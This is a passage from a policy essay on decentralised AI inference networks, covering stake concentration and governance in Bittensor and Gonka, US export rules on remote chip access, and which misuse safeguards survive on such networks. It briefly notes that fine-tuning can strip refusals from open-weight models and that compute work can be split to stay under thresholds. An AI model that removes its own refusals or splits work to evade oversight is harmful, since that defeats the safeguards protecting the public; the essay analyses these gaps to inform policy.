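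Governments can also misuse the control they have over a few companies. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as a punishment. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. That uncertainty is a drawback of concentration, because a government can use the same order to stop a dangerous model or to punish a company it dislikes. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the security teams that were using it to protect software.

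Both sides cite the history of encryption. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, notes that American attempts to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s generally failed. Gretzinger answers that anyone could copy encryption, whereas frontier AI depends on scarce chips. Girnus's comparison fits models whose weights are already public, while Gretzinger's answer applies to models that a company has not yet trained or has kept private. Inference networks run only models with public weights, so restricting the networks would do little to keep Mythos from North Korea, and guarding Anthropic's weights would do much more.

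The networks' effect, good or bad, falls on people who can't run a large model themselves and whom ordinary hosts won't serve. That excludes a well-funded spy agency, which can buy its own servers, but may include a dissident or a small-time fraudster whose accounts the big companies keep closing. Supporters often say the networks add no danger because anyone can already download the weights, but if that made the models just as easy for everyone to use, the networks would add no freedom either. The case for a network therefore depends on how many dissidents and fraudsters it would serve and how much harm the fraudsters could do with the models available at the time.

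Mistakes on the two sides also differ in how easily people can correct them. The Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days, but if Anthropic had published Mythos 5's weights, no order could have brought them back. Concentrated power can also become hard to reverse if a company or government uses its lead to shut out rivals permanently, but that would probably take longer than copying published weights. Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, a rough, unplanned compromise that lets security teams use each new capability to fix their software before everyone else has it. Inference networks don't shorten that delay, but they may let more people use a model once the delay is over.

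## Who controls the networks themselves?

A user who leaves OpenAI for a decentralised network may still depend on a small group of people. Whoever can change the network's software can change all its rules. Large coin holders may hold most of the votes, and validators can cut a host's income by scoring it badly. Gateways can turn users away. Large hosts have an advantage over small ones, and all hosts buy their chips from the same few manufacturers.

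Bittensor is a good case to study because it is large and records stakes and payments on a public blockchain. It is made up of subnets, such as Chutes, which are separate markets that each have their own task. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with room for 256 participants. The network's coin, TAO, was then worth $3.4 billion in total.

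### How Bittensor sets pay

A subnet's owner decides what work hosts do and how validators should score it. Each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the coins that it and its supporters have locked up. These supporters, called delegators, receive part of the validator's income. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how the software turns scores into pay:

1. Each validator gives every host a score.
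2. For each host, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. It lowers any score above that limit to the limit.
3. It multiplies each validator's score by that validator's stake and adds up the results.
4. The host's total, divided by the total for all hosts, is its share of the hosts' pay.

Host j's total is therefore

R<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> S<sub>i</sub> × min(W<sub>ij</sub>, L<sub>j</sub>),

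where S<sub>i</sub> is validator i's share of the stake, W<sub>ij</sub> its score for the host and L<sub>j</sub> the limit from step 2.

Suppose one validator has 60 per cent of the stake and two smaller ones have 40 per cent between them. The large validator scores host X at 0.2 and host Y at 0.8, while the small ones do the opposite. Validators with only 40 per cent of the stake gave X a score of 0.8, so the software cuts their scores for X to 0.2, and X's total is 0.2. Y's total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Y therefore gets 74 per cent of the pay. It would get 56 per cent if the software averaged the scores by stake.

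The limit stops validators with a minority of the stake from overpaying a friend, but those with a majority can still do so. A validator's pay rises with its stake and with how closely it agrees with the weighted majority. A small validator may therefore earn less if it rates good work highly before the large ones do.

Subnet owners also have a lot of power. For years, hosts and validators each received 41 per cent of a subnet's new coins, and the owner received 18 per cent. Bittensor's *Releases* describes an upgrade in October 2026 that lets owners change the split once a week and take up to 33 per cent, as long as hosts get at least 33 per cent. Owners do not need the hosts' consent to change the split, but they may lose hosts to other subnets if they take too much.

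### Who held the stake

Lui and Sun analysed daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets then active. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together have formed a majority and set hosts' pay.

These percentages make the concentration look somewhat worse than it was. Most of the wallets belonged to hosts, whose stake does not count when validators score work. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held a median of 66 per cent of the stake. The percentages also count wallets that came and went over nearly two years. The study's snapshots of single days, weeks and months are more useful. In these, 1 to 2 per cent of wallets were typically enough for a majority of the stake, or three to five wallets in a full subnet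 of 256.

One investor can own several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher than it appears. A large validator may also be voting with coins that belong to thousands of delegators. The delegators can move their coins elsewhere, but until they do, the validator decides how to vote with them.

Lui and Sun also conclude that stake drives rewards much more than performance does, but their evidence is stronger for validators than for hosts. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, as expected from the rules. Among hosts it was 0.50 to 0.80, but a host's own stake is not part of the pay formula. The correlation may arise because hosts that earn more coins have more to stake. The performance measure is also a score based on validators' agreement, so it would miss good work that the large validators had overlooked.

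Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, which gives them an interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their data also end on February 12, 2025, so they don't cover a major redesign called Dynamic TAO that began the next day. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided how to divide new coins among subnets. Since the redesign, each subnet has had its own token, and subnets whose tokens have a higher market price receive more of the new coins. This moved power over a subnet's income from the largest validators to whoever can buy or sell a lot of its tokens.

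According to Bittensor's *v441 upgrade*, 48.7 per cent of all TAO ever issued was on the root network in July 2026, as was 73 per cent of all staked TAO. Root is a pool in which validators compete for a limited number of places by attracting stake. The totals do not show how the coins are divided among those validators, so it is unclear from them whether concentration has fallen since 2025. The same upgrade let root validators choose which subnets' tokens to hold on their supporters' behalf, although a later release limited any one subnet's tokens to a sixteenth of the holdings. Since token prices affect subnets' income, large validators may have regained some of the influence they lost in the redesign.

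Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their tests, this raised the share of wallets that would have to band together for a majority to about 20 per cent. A rich holder could get round the cap by spreading coins over several wallets, though registering each one would take some effort.

### Three keys to the software

Bittensor's *Governance* explains that upgrades and other privileged operations require signatures from two of the Triumvirate's three keys, which belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Bittensor previously had a senate of leading validators that approved the Triumvirate's proposals, but the developers removed it. The documentation states that "there is no on-chain voting today," so stake does not give anyone a vote on changes to the software.

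*Runtime 452 (proposed)*, an August 2026 release notice from RaoFoundation, describes how an automated system publishes new code and submits it to the blockchain, where the upgrade takes effect once the Triumvirate signs. Anyone can check that the published code matches what the Triumvirate is approving. But a host or coin holder who dislikes the change can only complain, leave, or copy the software and start a rival network.

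TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reports that when Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, he admitted that the blockchain was not fully decentralised. The foundation still paid for infrastructure and ran important machines.

### The Covenant AI dispute

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, where it ran three subnets (Templar, Basilica and Grail). It had recently finished training Covenant-72B, Bittensor's best-known achievement. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026), more than 70 contributors trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, and it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023.

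Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "a lie". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his claim that Bittensor co-founder Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and changed the network whenever he liked. Dare also accused Steeves of four hostile acts against Covenant AI. Steeves answered these accusations the next day (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

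| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves stopped new coins from reaching Covenant AI's subnets | He had no power to do this. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affected their income as any sale would | The ledger records the sales and the subnets' income |
| He took away the team's control of its chat channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | The chat is not on the ledger, but Steeves admits the temporary restriction |
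| He declared the team's infrastructure obsolete | He was not sure what this meant | The allegation is too vague to check without more detail |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The ledger records their size and timing, but not his motive |
| He controls the Triumvirate | He did not address this | The ledger records signatures, but not who influences the signers |

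Steeves and Dare could both be partly right about the subnets' income. A large holder who sells a subnet's tokens lowers their price and therefore the subnet's share of new coins, and needs no special access to the software to do this. Steeves said he sold because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all their rewards. Even if that was a good reason, Dare's team still depended on the decisions of one wealthy backer.

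That dependence may have gone further. Another subnet owner, known as Fish, told the community that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, handed them to Dare and given him start-up money. Fish meant this as a defence of Steeves, but it suggests that the founder's influence came as much from patronage as from the three keys.

Dare's own conduct damaged his case. TAO Daily found two transfers on the ledger from his sale of subnet tokens, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, worth about $10 million in total. CryptoSlate's *Bittensor sheds $900 million in market value as key AI developer exits* says that he sold before the announcement, while TAO Daily says he sold after it. TAO's price fell by about a quarter, from $338 to $253, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*. Investors in Covenant AI's subnets lost heavily. Siam Kidd,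 who runs a fund that invests in Bittensor, described the dispute as a quarrel over deleted chat messages that got out of hand, rather than a matter of principle.

Dare could be right about who runs the network even though he sold at a convenient moment. Bittensor's own documentation supports the most important part of his complaint by confirming that one foundation's keys control upgrades and that nobody else has a vote. Dare has not shown that Steeves tells the keyholders what to sign.

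### Reforms since April

Steeves responded by making it possible for subnets to change hands. Investors can now lock a subnet's tokens to earn "conviction", a score meant to reward long-term commitment. TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here’s how to track which subnets are locking up* describes the launch in May 2026, when the score did not yet affect ownership. Arbos's *The V431 Upgrade* (2026) explains that an upgrade in July allowed takeovers of subnets more than a year old. Once a subnet's total conviction passed 10 per cent of its tokens, the account with the highest score became the owner.

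Under this rule, a challenger could benefit from tokens that other people had locked for their own reasons. Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026) reports that since August 14, one account must pass 18 per cent by itself, although backers can lock their tokens in its favour. Conviction also builds gradually. At July's settings, it reaches 63 per cent of the locked amount after about 43 days and 86 per cent after about 86 days. A challenger must therefore lock about 28 per cent of the eligible tokens to take over after 43 days, or about 21 per cent to take over after 86 days. The current owner's tokens count in full immediately.

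The reform would help if another owner walked away. But it lets people with enough money replace an owner, whether or not the hosts and users want a new one. It also leaves the Triumvirate in place, and both versions of the takeover rule came through upgrades that the Triumvirate had to sign.

Steeves promised to change that too. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, his plan was to introduce on-chain governance in the summer of 2026 and eventually dissolve the foundation. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out the intended procedure:

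1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to approve it, with two of its three members in favour.
3. Up to 32 voters can then review it. Half the seats go to accounts with the most stake and half to the owners of the most valuable subnets.
4. If at least 51 per cent of the voters object within one to two days, the change fails. If they do nothing, it takes effect.

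This would give people outside the foundation a real veto for the first time since the senate disappeared. With all 32 seats filled, 17 voters would have to notice a bad proposal and object within two days to block it. They could not make proposals, and replacing a member of the Triumvirate would require the Triumvirate's approval. The system was not yet running in early August, and none of the upgrades Bittensor lists through October would introduce it.

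### Votes from computing power

Gonka's rules give votes only to people who run machines, known as hosts, and not to people who just hold coins. Gonka calculates each host's voting weight from the computing power the host proves in regular tests (Gonka, 2025). A host can use 20 per cent of that weight freely but must lock up coins as collateral to use the rest. Hosts vote on software upgrades, prices, the list of approved models and the use of a community fund. On Bittensor, three keyholders or a subnet's owner make some of these decisions.

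This keeps out passive investors, including the founders, who were allotted 20 per cent of all coins but cannot vote with them unless they also run machines. However, the formula favours the owners of large fleets. A host with 400 chips has 100 times the vote of one with four similar chips, and it can use the extra coins it earns as collateral. The paper gives no figures for how votes are divided in practice.

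A large newcomer could even outvote all the existing hosts. Gonka had just over 4,000 chips in April 2026. Suppose each was about as powerful as an H100 and every host had posted full collateral. A company with no coins could use only a fifth of its weight, so it would need more than 20,000 such chips to outvote them. With full collateral, it would need slightly more than 4,000. At the 100 coins per H100 in Gonka's example, that collateral would be about 400,000 coins, not much more than the 323,000 the network initially issued each day. Buying that many at once might be difficult because earned coins unlock only gradually, but the chips would be a small purchase for a large cloud firm.

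A hostile voter also has less to lose when votes come from computing power instead of coins. Somebody who buys a majority of the stake in Bittensor and then ruins the network destroys the value of their own coins. Somebody who rents chips to outvote Gonka's hosts can return them afterwards and lose only the rent and any fall in the value of their collateral. Gonka confiscates collateral for cheating or poor performance, but not for voting for a self-serving rule. On the other hand, a Gonka host loses its votes when it stops contributing machines, whereas an early investor in Bittensor can keep influence for years without doing any work. Because Gonka's votes come from chips, the manufacturers and governments that decide who can buy chips also affect who can vote.

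## Do the networks weaken export controls on AI chips?

American law stops companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China and requires a licence for many others. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), traces the policy to October 2022 and says it is meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get to develop and deploy frontier models. The controls also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a subsidiary in Singapore can't freely buy the chips either. A decentralised network could undermine the controls if it let a company that can't buy the chips run its work on them remotely.

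Regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023 the controls have covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Most gaming cards fall below that threshold, but a few of the most powerful exceed it, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 (about 5,300) and RTX 5090 (about 6,700).

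### Why renting a chip was not an export

When a company in Shenzhen rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data crosses the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity this way. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Similarly, BIS allowed foreigners to use software on American servers as long as they couldn't download it.

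These opinions date from before anyone needed thousands of chips to train a language model. Chinese companies later used the gap to rent chips they could not buy. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) cites Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August BIS was examining how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

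Congress has tried to close the gap through legislation. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. In mid-November, Tang still described it as a bill that had passed the House, while senators worked on separate chip legislation. By then, the Commerce Department had already acted.

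### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The licence requirement still applies to the chips, although some accounts, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will give companies from certain countries a large amount of computing power. If a data centre starts serving such companies after it has the chips, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must get the licence.

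| Part of the rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Restricted customers | Companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. These countries include China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and Cuba |
| Chips | Advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory is outside this control |
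| Threshold | More than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across "linked data centers" |
| Exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies |
| Existing services | Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence |
| Public comment | Until January 19, 2027 |

The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a licence is possible.

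A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This part may affect networks sooner than the rest of the rule, because a Malaysian firm that wants to become a host now needs a licensed supplier even if it never serves a Chinese customer.

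Two definitions matter for networks. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when somebody deliberately avoids finding out. A host therefore can't protect itself by refusing to ask who its customers are. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes data centres as "linked" if their connections let them work as one by pooling machines, sharing jobs and keeping copies of the same data. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together.

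### Does buying answers count?

The rule plainly covers renting hardware. Most inference networks instead sell a model's answers, and the buyer never controls a machine. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a company that buys this service.

Some of the Bureau of Industry and Security's wording suggests that inference counts when a Chinese company rents the servers and runs the model itself. The bureau refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a restricted company, and says it is concerned about the "training or running" of advanced models. It also saw a need to exempt recommender systems, which mostly run trained models on users' data.

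On the other hand, the rule's official summary refers to supplying "compute" and does not mention answers. Somebody who sends a prompt to Gonka gets text back and can't use the chips for anything else. Wiley also finds that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote use without fully overturning it, so the old view of hosted software may still protect ordinary per-token sales. A Chinese company that reserved a hundred servers to run one model would have a weak case that it was buying answers. For everyday use, the more natural reading is that the rule doesn't apply, but BIS would have to confirm that.

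The question matters only for very large customers. At 967 tokens per second each, the rate SemiAnalysis calculated for GLM-5, 760 chips would produce about 63 billion tokens a day. That rate is for a newer, faster chip than the H100, so 760 H100s would produce less, but probably still billions. Chutes handled roughly 100 billion tokens a day for all its customers in March. A Chinese start-up that buys a few million tokens a day is far below the threshold under either reading.

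### Who would have to apply?

The easiest case is a gateway firm that knows its customers, but even here the duty to apply for a licence may fall on the wrong party. Suppose a gateway in Singapore passes requests to several small data-centre companies. It signs the contracts and sends the invoices, so it can find out that a customer belongs to a Chinese group and see how much that customer uses. But only the hosts have chips to ship or transfer, so they would have to apply, although they see only a stream of jobs. BIS might treat the gateway as an operator because it decides which machine does each job. Otherwise, the hosts would need a contract requiring the gateway to tell them how much of their capacity goes to restricted companies. Their lawyers would have good reason to demand one, given how BIS defines knowledge.

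The rule is harder to apply to a marketplace of small hosts, such as Akash. It clearly covers what each host sells, because the customer rents the machine, but a host with eight H100s has only about 1 per cent of the threshold. It would need a licence only if the hosts counted as linked data centres. An ordinary rental marketplace fits that definition poorly because each host rents out its machine independently. A network that balances requests among hosts with identical copies of a model fits better. If Gonka's hosts counted as linked, its roughly 4,000 chips would total more than five times the threshold, assuming each matched an H100, and the network would cross the threshold once restricted companies used about a fifth of its capacity. Whether each host needed a licence would then depend on those companies' total use of the network, which no host could see.

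Small hosts might also fall outside the rule for simpler reasons. Many gaming cards are too weak to count as advanced chips. It would take about 2,270 RTX 4090s to reach the threshold, and it is unclear whether a home with one card counts as a data centre. An American who bought a card in the United States and kept it there does not seem to have exported or transferred anything, even if someone in China uses it remotely.

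If a network has no operator, there may be nobody who can apply for a licence with the necessary facts. When a protocol passes anonymous requests directly to hosts, the hosts own the chips but can't learn where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, and the user, who does know, has no chips to license. BIS would have to rely on chip sellers, who might learn that a buyer planned to join such a network, but this wouldn't affect chips already in people's homes. BIS can threaten to cut off a data-centre company's future supplies, but that threat means little to somebody who already has the only card he wants.

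This third case is rarer than the word "decentralised" implies. Gonka has a list of accounts that may open deposits, and Chutes routes requests through a central server, so in each network a person could identify customers or stop serving them. Chutes currently asks users only for a username, which isn't enough to apply the rule, but it could choose to collect more.

### Splitting purchases and knowing customers

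In compute structuring, a customer splits computing work among suppliers so that each part stays below a legal threshold. Bank regulators use the term "structuring" for a similar practice. Banks in many countries must report large cash deposits, and some customers avoid the report by splitting their money into smaller deposits.

The rule deals with one form of this by counting linked data centres together. That helps when one operator has several sites, but unrelated suppliers aren't linked merely by sharing a customer. Each would see a modest customer, and only someone with information from all of them would see the total. The reference to "indirect" access might cover a middleman who buys capacity from several suppliers and resells it, provided the suppliers have reason to suspect he is doing so.

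Structuring is hard to recognise on a decentralised network because the network splits every customer's work anyway. A bank can ask why a customer made nine deposits in one afternoon, but a network's software may send one customer's requests to 200 hosts in that time to balance the load, whether the customer is a hospital or a front company. An investigator would have to examine accounts at the gateway, because the pattern of work on the hosts' machines would look normal.

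Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to solve the problem at that point. Before serving a customer, a supplier establishes the customer's legal name, who owns it and where its parent company is headquartered. The supplier then keeps checking whether the customer's use matches what it said. The November rule requires data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already used a similar condition for chips sold inside China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

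A network could limit thorough checks to large customers. A threshold of 760 H100s is high enough for students and small businesses to stay lightly supervised. But a gateway that checks only large accounts must also detect when many small ones belong to the same customer, which is hard if opening an account requires only a username. Gateways would also have to compare records with one another, even though they compete and may have promised their users privacy.

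### Training and inference under the same threshold

Thresholds based on computing power rest on the assumption that serious work happens in one place. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, which runs across several clusters, from decentralised training by a community of contributors. Policymakers often confuse the two, although a company with three large sites is much easier to find than a thousand volunteers. They argue that both kinds of training increase the risk of compute structuring (splitting up work to stay below the thresholds) and make a training run harder to detect and shut down. They still conclude that export controls remain relevant.

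Their concern is training, where the threshold leaves less room than it might seem. Suppose a restricted company used 760 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. It could perform

760 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>

operations, where the last number in the product is the seconds in 100 days. This is between five and six times as much as Covenant-72B needed, but only about an eighth of what GPT-4 did and a two-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. To train a frontier model without a licence, a company would therefore have to combine a very large number of separate suppliers. It would pay for this in efficiency, because the machines must keep exchanging what they have learned.

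Inference is easier to divide than training. If hosts keep whole copies of a model, splitting 10,000 requests among 50 of them barely reduces speed. In practice, the threshold also allows much more inference than training. Ninety-five eight-chip servers could hold about 31 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, enough to serve many people.

Distributed computing undermines a threshold far more easily for inference than for training, but the user gains less. Evading a threshold on training could produce a new model, whereas evading one on inference provides answers from an open-weight model that a Chinese company can already download and run on whatever chips it has. Extra inference is still valuable when chips are scarce. A company could use it to write software, generate training data or supply the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs, so inference can also contribute to training.

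### Published weights

Export controls do not stop hosts from getting the models. American regulations generally exclude software and technology that somebody has published for anyone to take, which is why a programmer in Brazil can download an American open-weight model without a licence. Even the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious American attempt to control weights, left open models alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied its new control to certain advanced closed-weight models. The government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed its category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. (Closed models are still within Washington's reach, as the order against Anthropic in June showed.)

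Publishing a model's weights allows it to reach customers on chips that its developer couldn't have bought. Moonshot stopped taking subscribers in July because it had run out of computing capacity, a shortage that American policy is meant to cause. But anyone abroad with enough chips can serve the Kimi models whose weights Moonshot has published, including to customers in Germany or Brazil. The November rule probably doesn't prevent this, because the host provides the computing power to its own customers, not "to or for" Moonshot. A revenue-sharing licence of the kind Alibaba has considered would weaken that argument.

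Decentralised networks contribute to this effect, but conventional cloud firms such as Fireworks contribute far more because they handle much more traffic. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may now train models at home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Publishing weights lets the laboratories have their models run overseas without renting chips, though they give up most of the income.

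### The stock of chips

The best argument that decentralised networks will not make export controls useless is that they cannot make chips. Every H100 on Gonka came from Nvidia, and a network can only change who uses it. As long as a few companies make the best chips, governments can limit how many exist in total and where most of them go.

The networks are a much smaller gap in export controls than smuggling. According to SemiAnalysis data reported by AIAIAI.FYI, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Even if a Chinese company took over every chip on Gonka, it would gain less than half a per cent of what smugglers had already supplied.

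The networks could still weaken export controls without adding to the total stock of chips. The controls are meant to keep particular companies from using chips that others are allowed to own, and most of the world's advanced chips are outside China. If Epoch AI is right that a significant fraction sits idle for long periods, a large, open marketplace could give restricted companies more computing power. Today's networks are too small for this. Hardware marketplaces are the most important to monitor because they sell control of a machine, not just a model's answers.

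Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects to the ambition behind such controls. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that what people call AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computers, networks, data and software, so governing it as a whole would mean governing computing in general, which he considers unrealistic. His argument is persuasive against any plan to license gaming cards or inspect home computers, but weaker against a rule that begins at 760 H100s, because few organisations would reach that threshold unintentionally and a handful of firms supply the hardware.

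As chips improve, the rule will come closer to what Mueller describes. The threshold is fixed at 12 million TPP, which about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s already reach. If BIS doesn't raise it, the rule will gradually apply to smaller businesses, but raising it would let restricted companies rent more computing power without a licence.

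## Can misuse be detected, usage policies enforced and a model withdrawn?

If a customer asks a closed model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the company serving the model can intervene at six points. In May 2026, Ansari collected the main providers' documentation on these measures.

1. The company identifies the customer. Every request comes from an account, and in some circumstances Anthropic also collects an identity document or biometric data.
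2. It logs the request. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google for 90, though OpenAI lets some customers opt out of storage.
3. It screens the prompt, the answer or both, often with a separate model that recognises forbidden content.
4. It limits how fast each customer can send requests. Anthropic allows 50 a minute on its first tier and 4,000 on its fourth.
5. It slows, suspends or closes the account.
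6. It withdraws the model. Providers usually announce this in advance, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening of the government's order.

Companies differ most in how they screen. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers as part of the service, while OpenAI also offers a free checking tool that developers can call before or after a request. Google lets customers adjust its filters for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, but not the one for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

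A single supplier can also tighten its rules for all its users within hours. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how OctoML, which generated images for the website Civitai, put a new filter on all its output after a press investigation. A Civitai community manager warned users that the filter would probably block some harmless images.

### Which steps survive on a network

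| Step | Gateway | Host with a whole copy | Chain of hosts | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Yes, if it asks | No | No | Nobody to ask |
| Log requests | Yes, but without the text if the user encrypts it | Yes, without names, unless the model runs in an enclave | The first host can, without names | Only if the user wants to |
| Screen prompts and answers | Yes, if it can read them | Yes, if it can read them | The first host can | Only the model's own refusals |
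| Limit rates | Yes, per account | Only its total workload | Only each host's total workload | Only the speed of the hardware |
| Suspend a user | Yes, but the user can try another gateway | It can refuse a job, but not a person | Any host can refuse, until another replaces it | No |
| Withdraw the model | From its own service | From its own machine | Only if too few hosts remain to hold the model | Only the owner can |

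A gateway that identifies its users and can read what they send can do almost everything a central provider does, but a user it bans can go to a competitor.

A host that runs a whole copy of the model on ordinary hardware can read a request for ransomware, but it can't tell who sent it or whether the next request comes from the same person. When the model is split across a chain of hosts, the first host receives a list of numbers for each token of the prompt. It can look up which token each list represents because the weights are public. Each new token of the answer also passes through this host before the chain produces the next one, so the host can read nearly the whole conversation. Later hosts receive only activations, which they can't turn back into words with a simple look-up.

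On a private machine, the only obstacle to misuse is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Ansari cites research showing that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove these refusals. A separate filter at the gateway still works after they are removed, so networks that serve open-weight models have good reason to put their safeguards there.

### What Ansari's ratings measure

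Ansari's study covers 20 mechanisms, including the six steps above. Six of the 20 monitor what a system does, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict it. Major providers already have commercial technology in production for 15 of them. Ansari estimates that two more are two to three years away and another two are five to ten years away. Ansari calls the remaining one, measuring the energy each request uses, speculative.

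A mechanism in production can still be easy to evade, so Ansari also rated each one against adversaries ranging in capability from casual offenders to states. The numbers below are how many of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against each type of adversary.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer, who serves the model to others | 9 | 2 | 0 |

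Existing tools work best against casual users when the company serving them wants to stop misuse. Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate against a state that deploys the model itself, and three partly adequate: enclave attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of other software, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that even a state must go through a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, but a state can run an open-weight model on its own chips without one.

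The deployer row matters more for networks, because a host is a deployer and may be anonymous. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, whose services have central staff and identifiable customers. It shows what a gateway could voluntarily adopt, but is little guide to what hosts would do. A network at least has an identity that somebody can monitor, unlike a model on a private machine.

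The exact counts depend on judgement, because one author assigned the ratings and a second person checked only the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five. Some results are also hard to reconcile. For example, Ansari rates enclave attestation as adequate against a moderately capable person who has altered a model, but only partly adequate against a less capable one. Still, controls plausibly weaken as an adversary gains control of the machines, and the ratings don't need to be exact to support that.

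### Who can forbid a request

A developer's usage policy specifies what users may not generate and where they may not use the model (Stanford CRFM, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, 2024). With a closed model, the developer can enforce its policy even through a reseller. The terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* require customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud to follow Anthropic's policy and help Anthropic verify who they are and how they use the model.

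The developer of an open-weight model can put similar rules in its licence, but it will usually learn of a breach only if a victim, a journalist or the user discloses it. It could then end the licence or sue, if it can find the user, but the user's copy would keep working.

A gateway writes its own terms of service. It can look for breaches in whatever it is able and willing to read, or act on complaints. Its main sanction is to close the account. Under Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026), a user whose account is closed for a breach normally forfeits any unused prepaid balance. The terms also require users to obey each model's licence, so Chutes could enforce a developer's policy for the developer. However, it doesn't review requests in advance and accepts no duty to monitor them.

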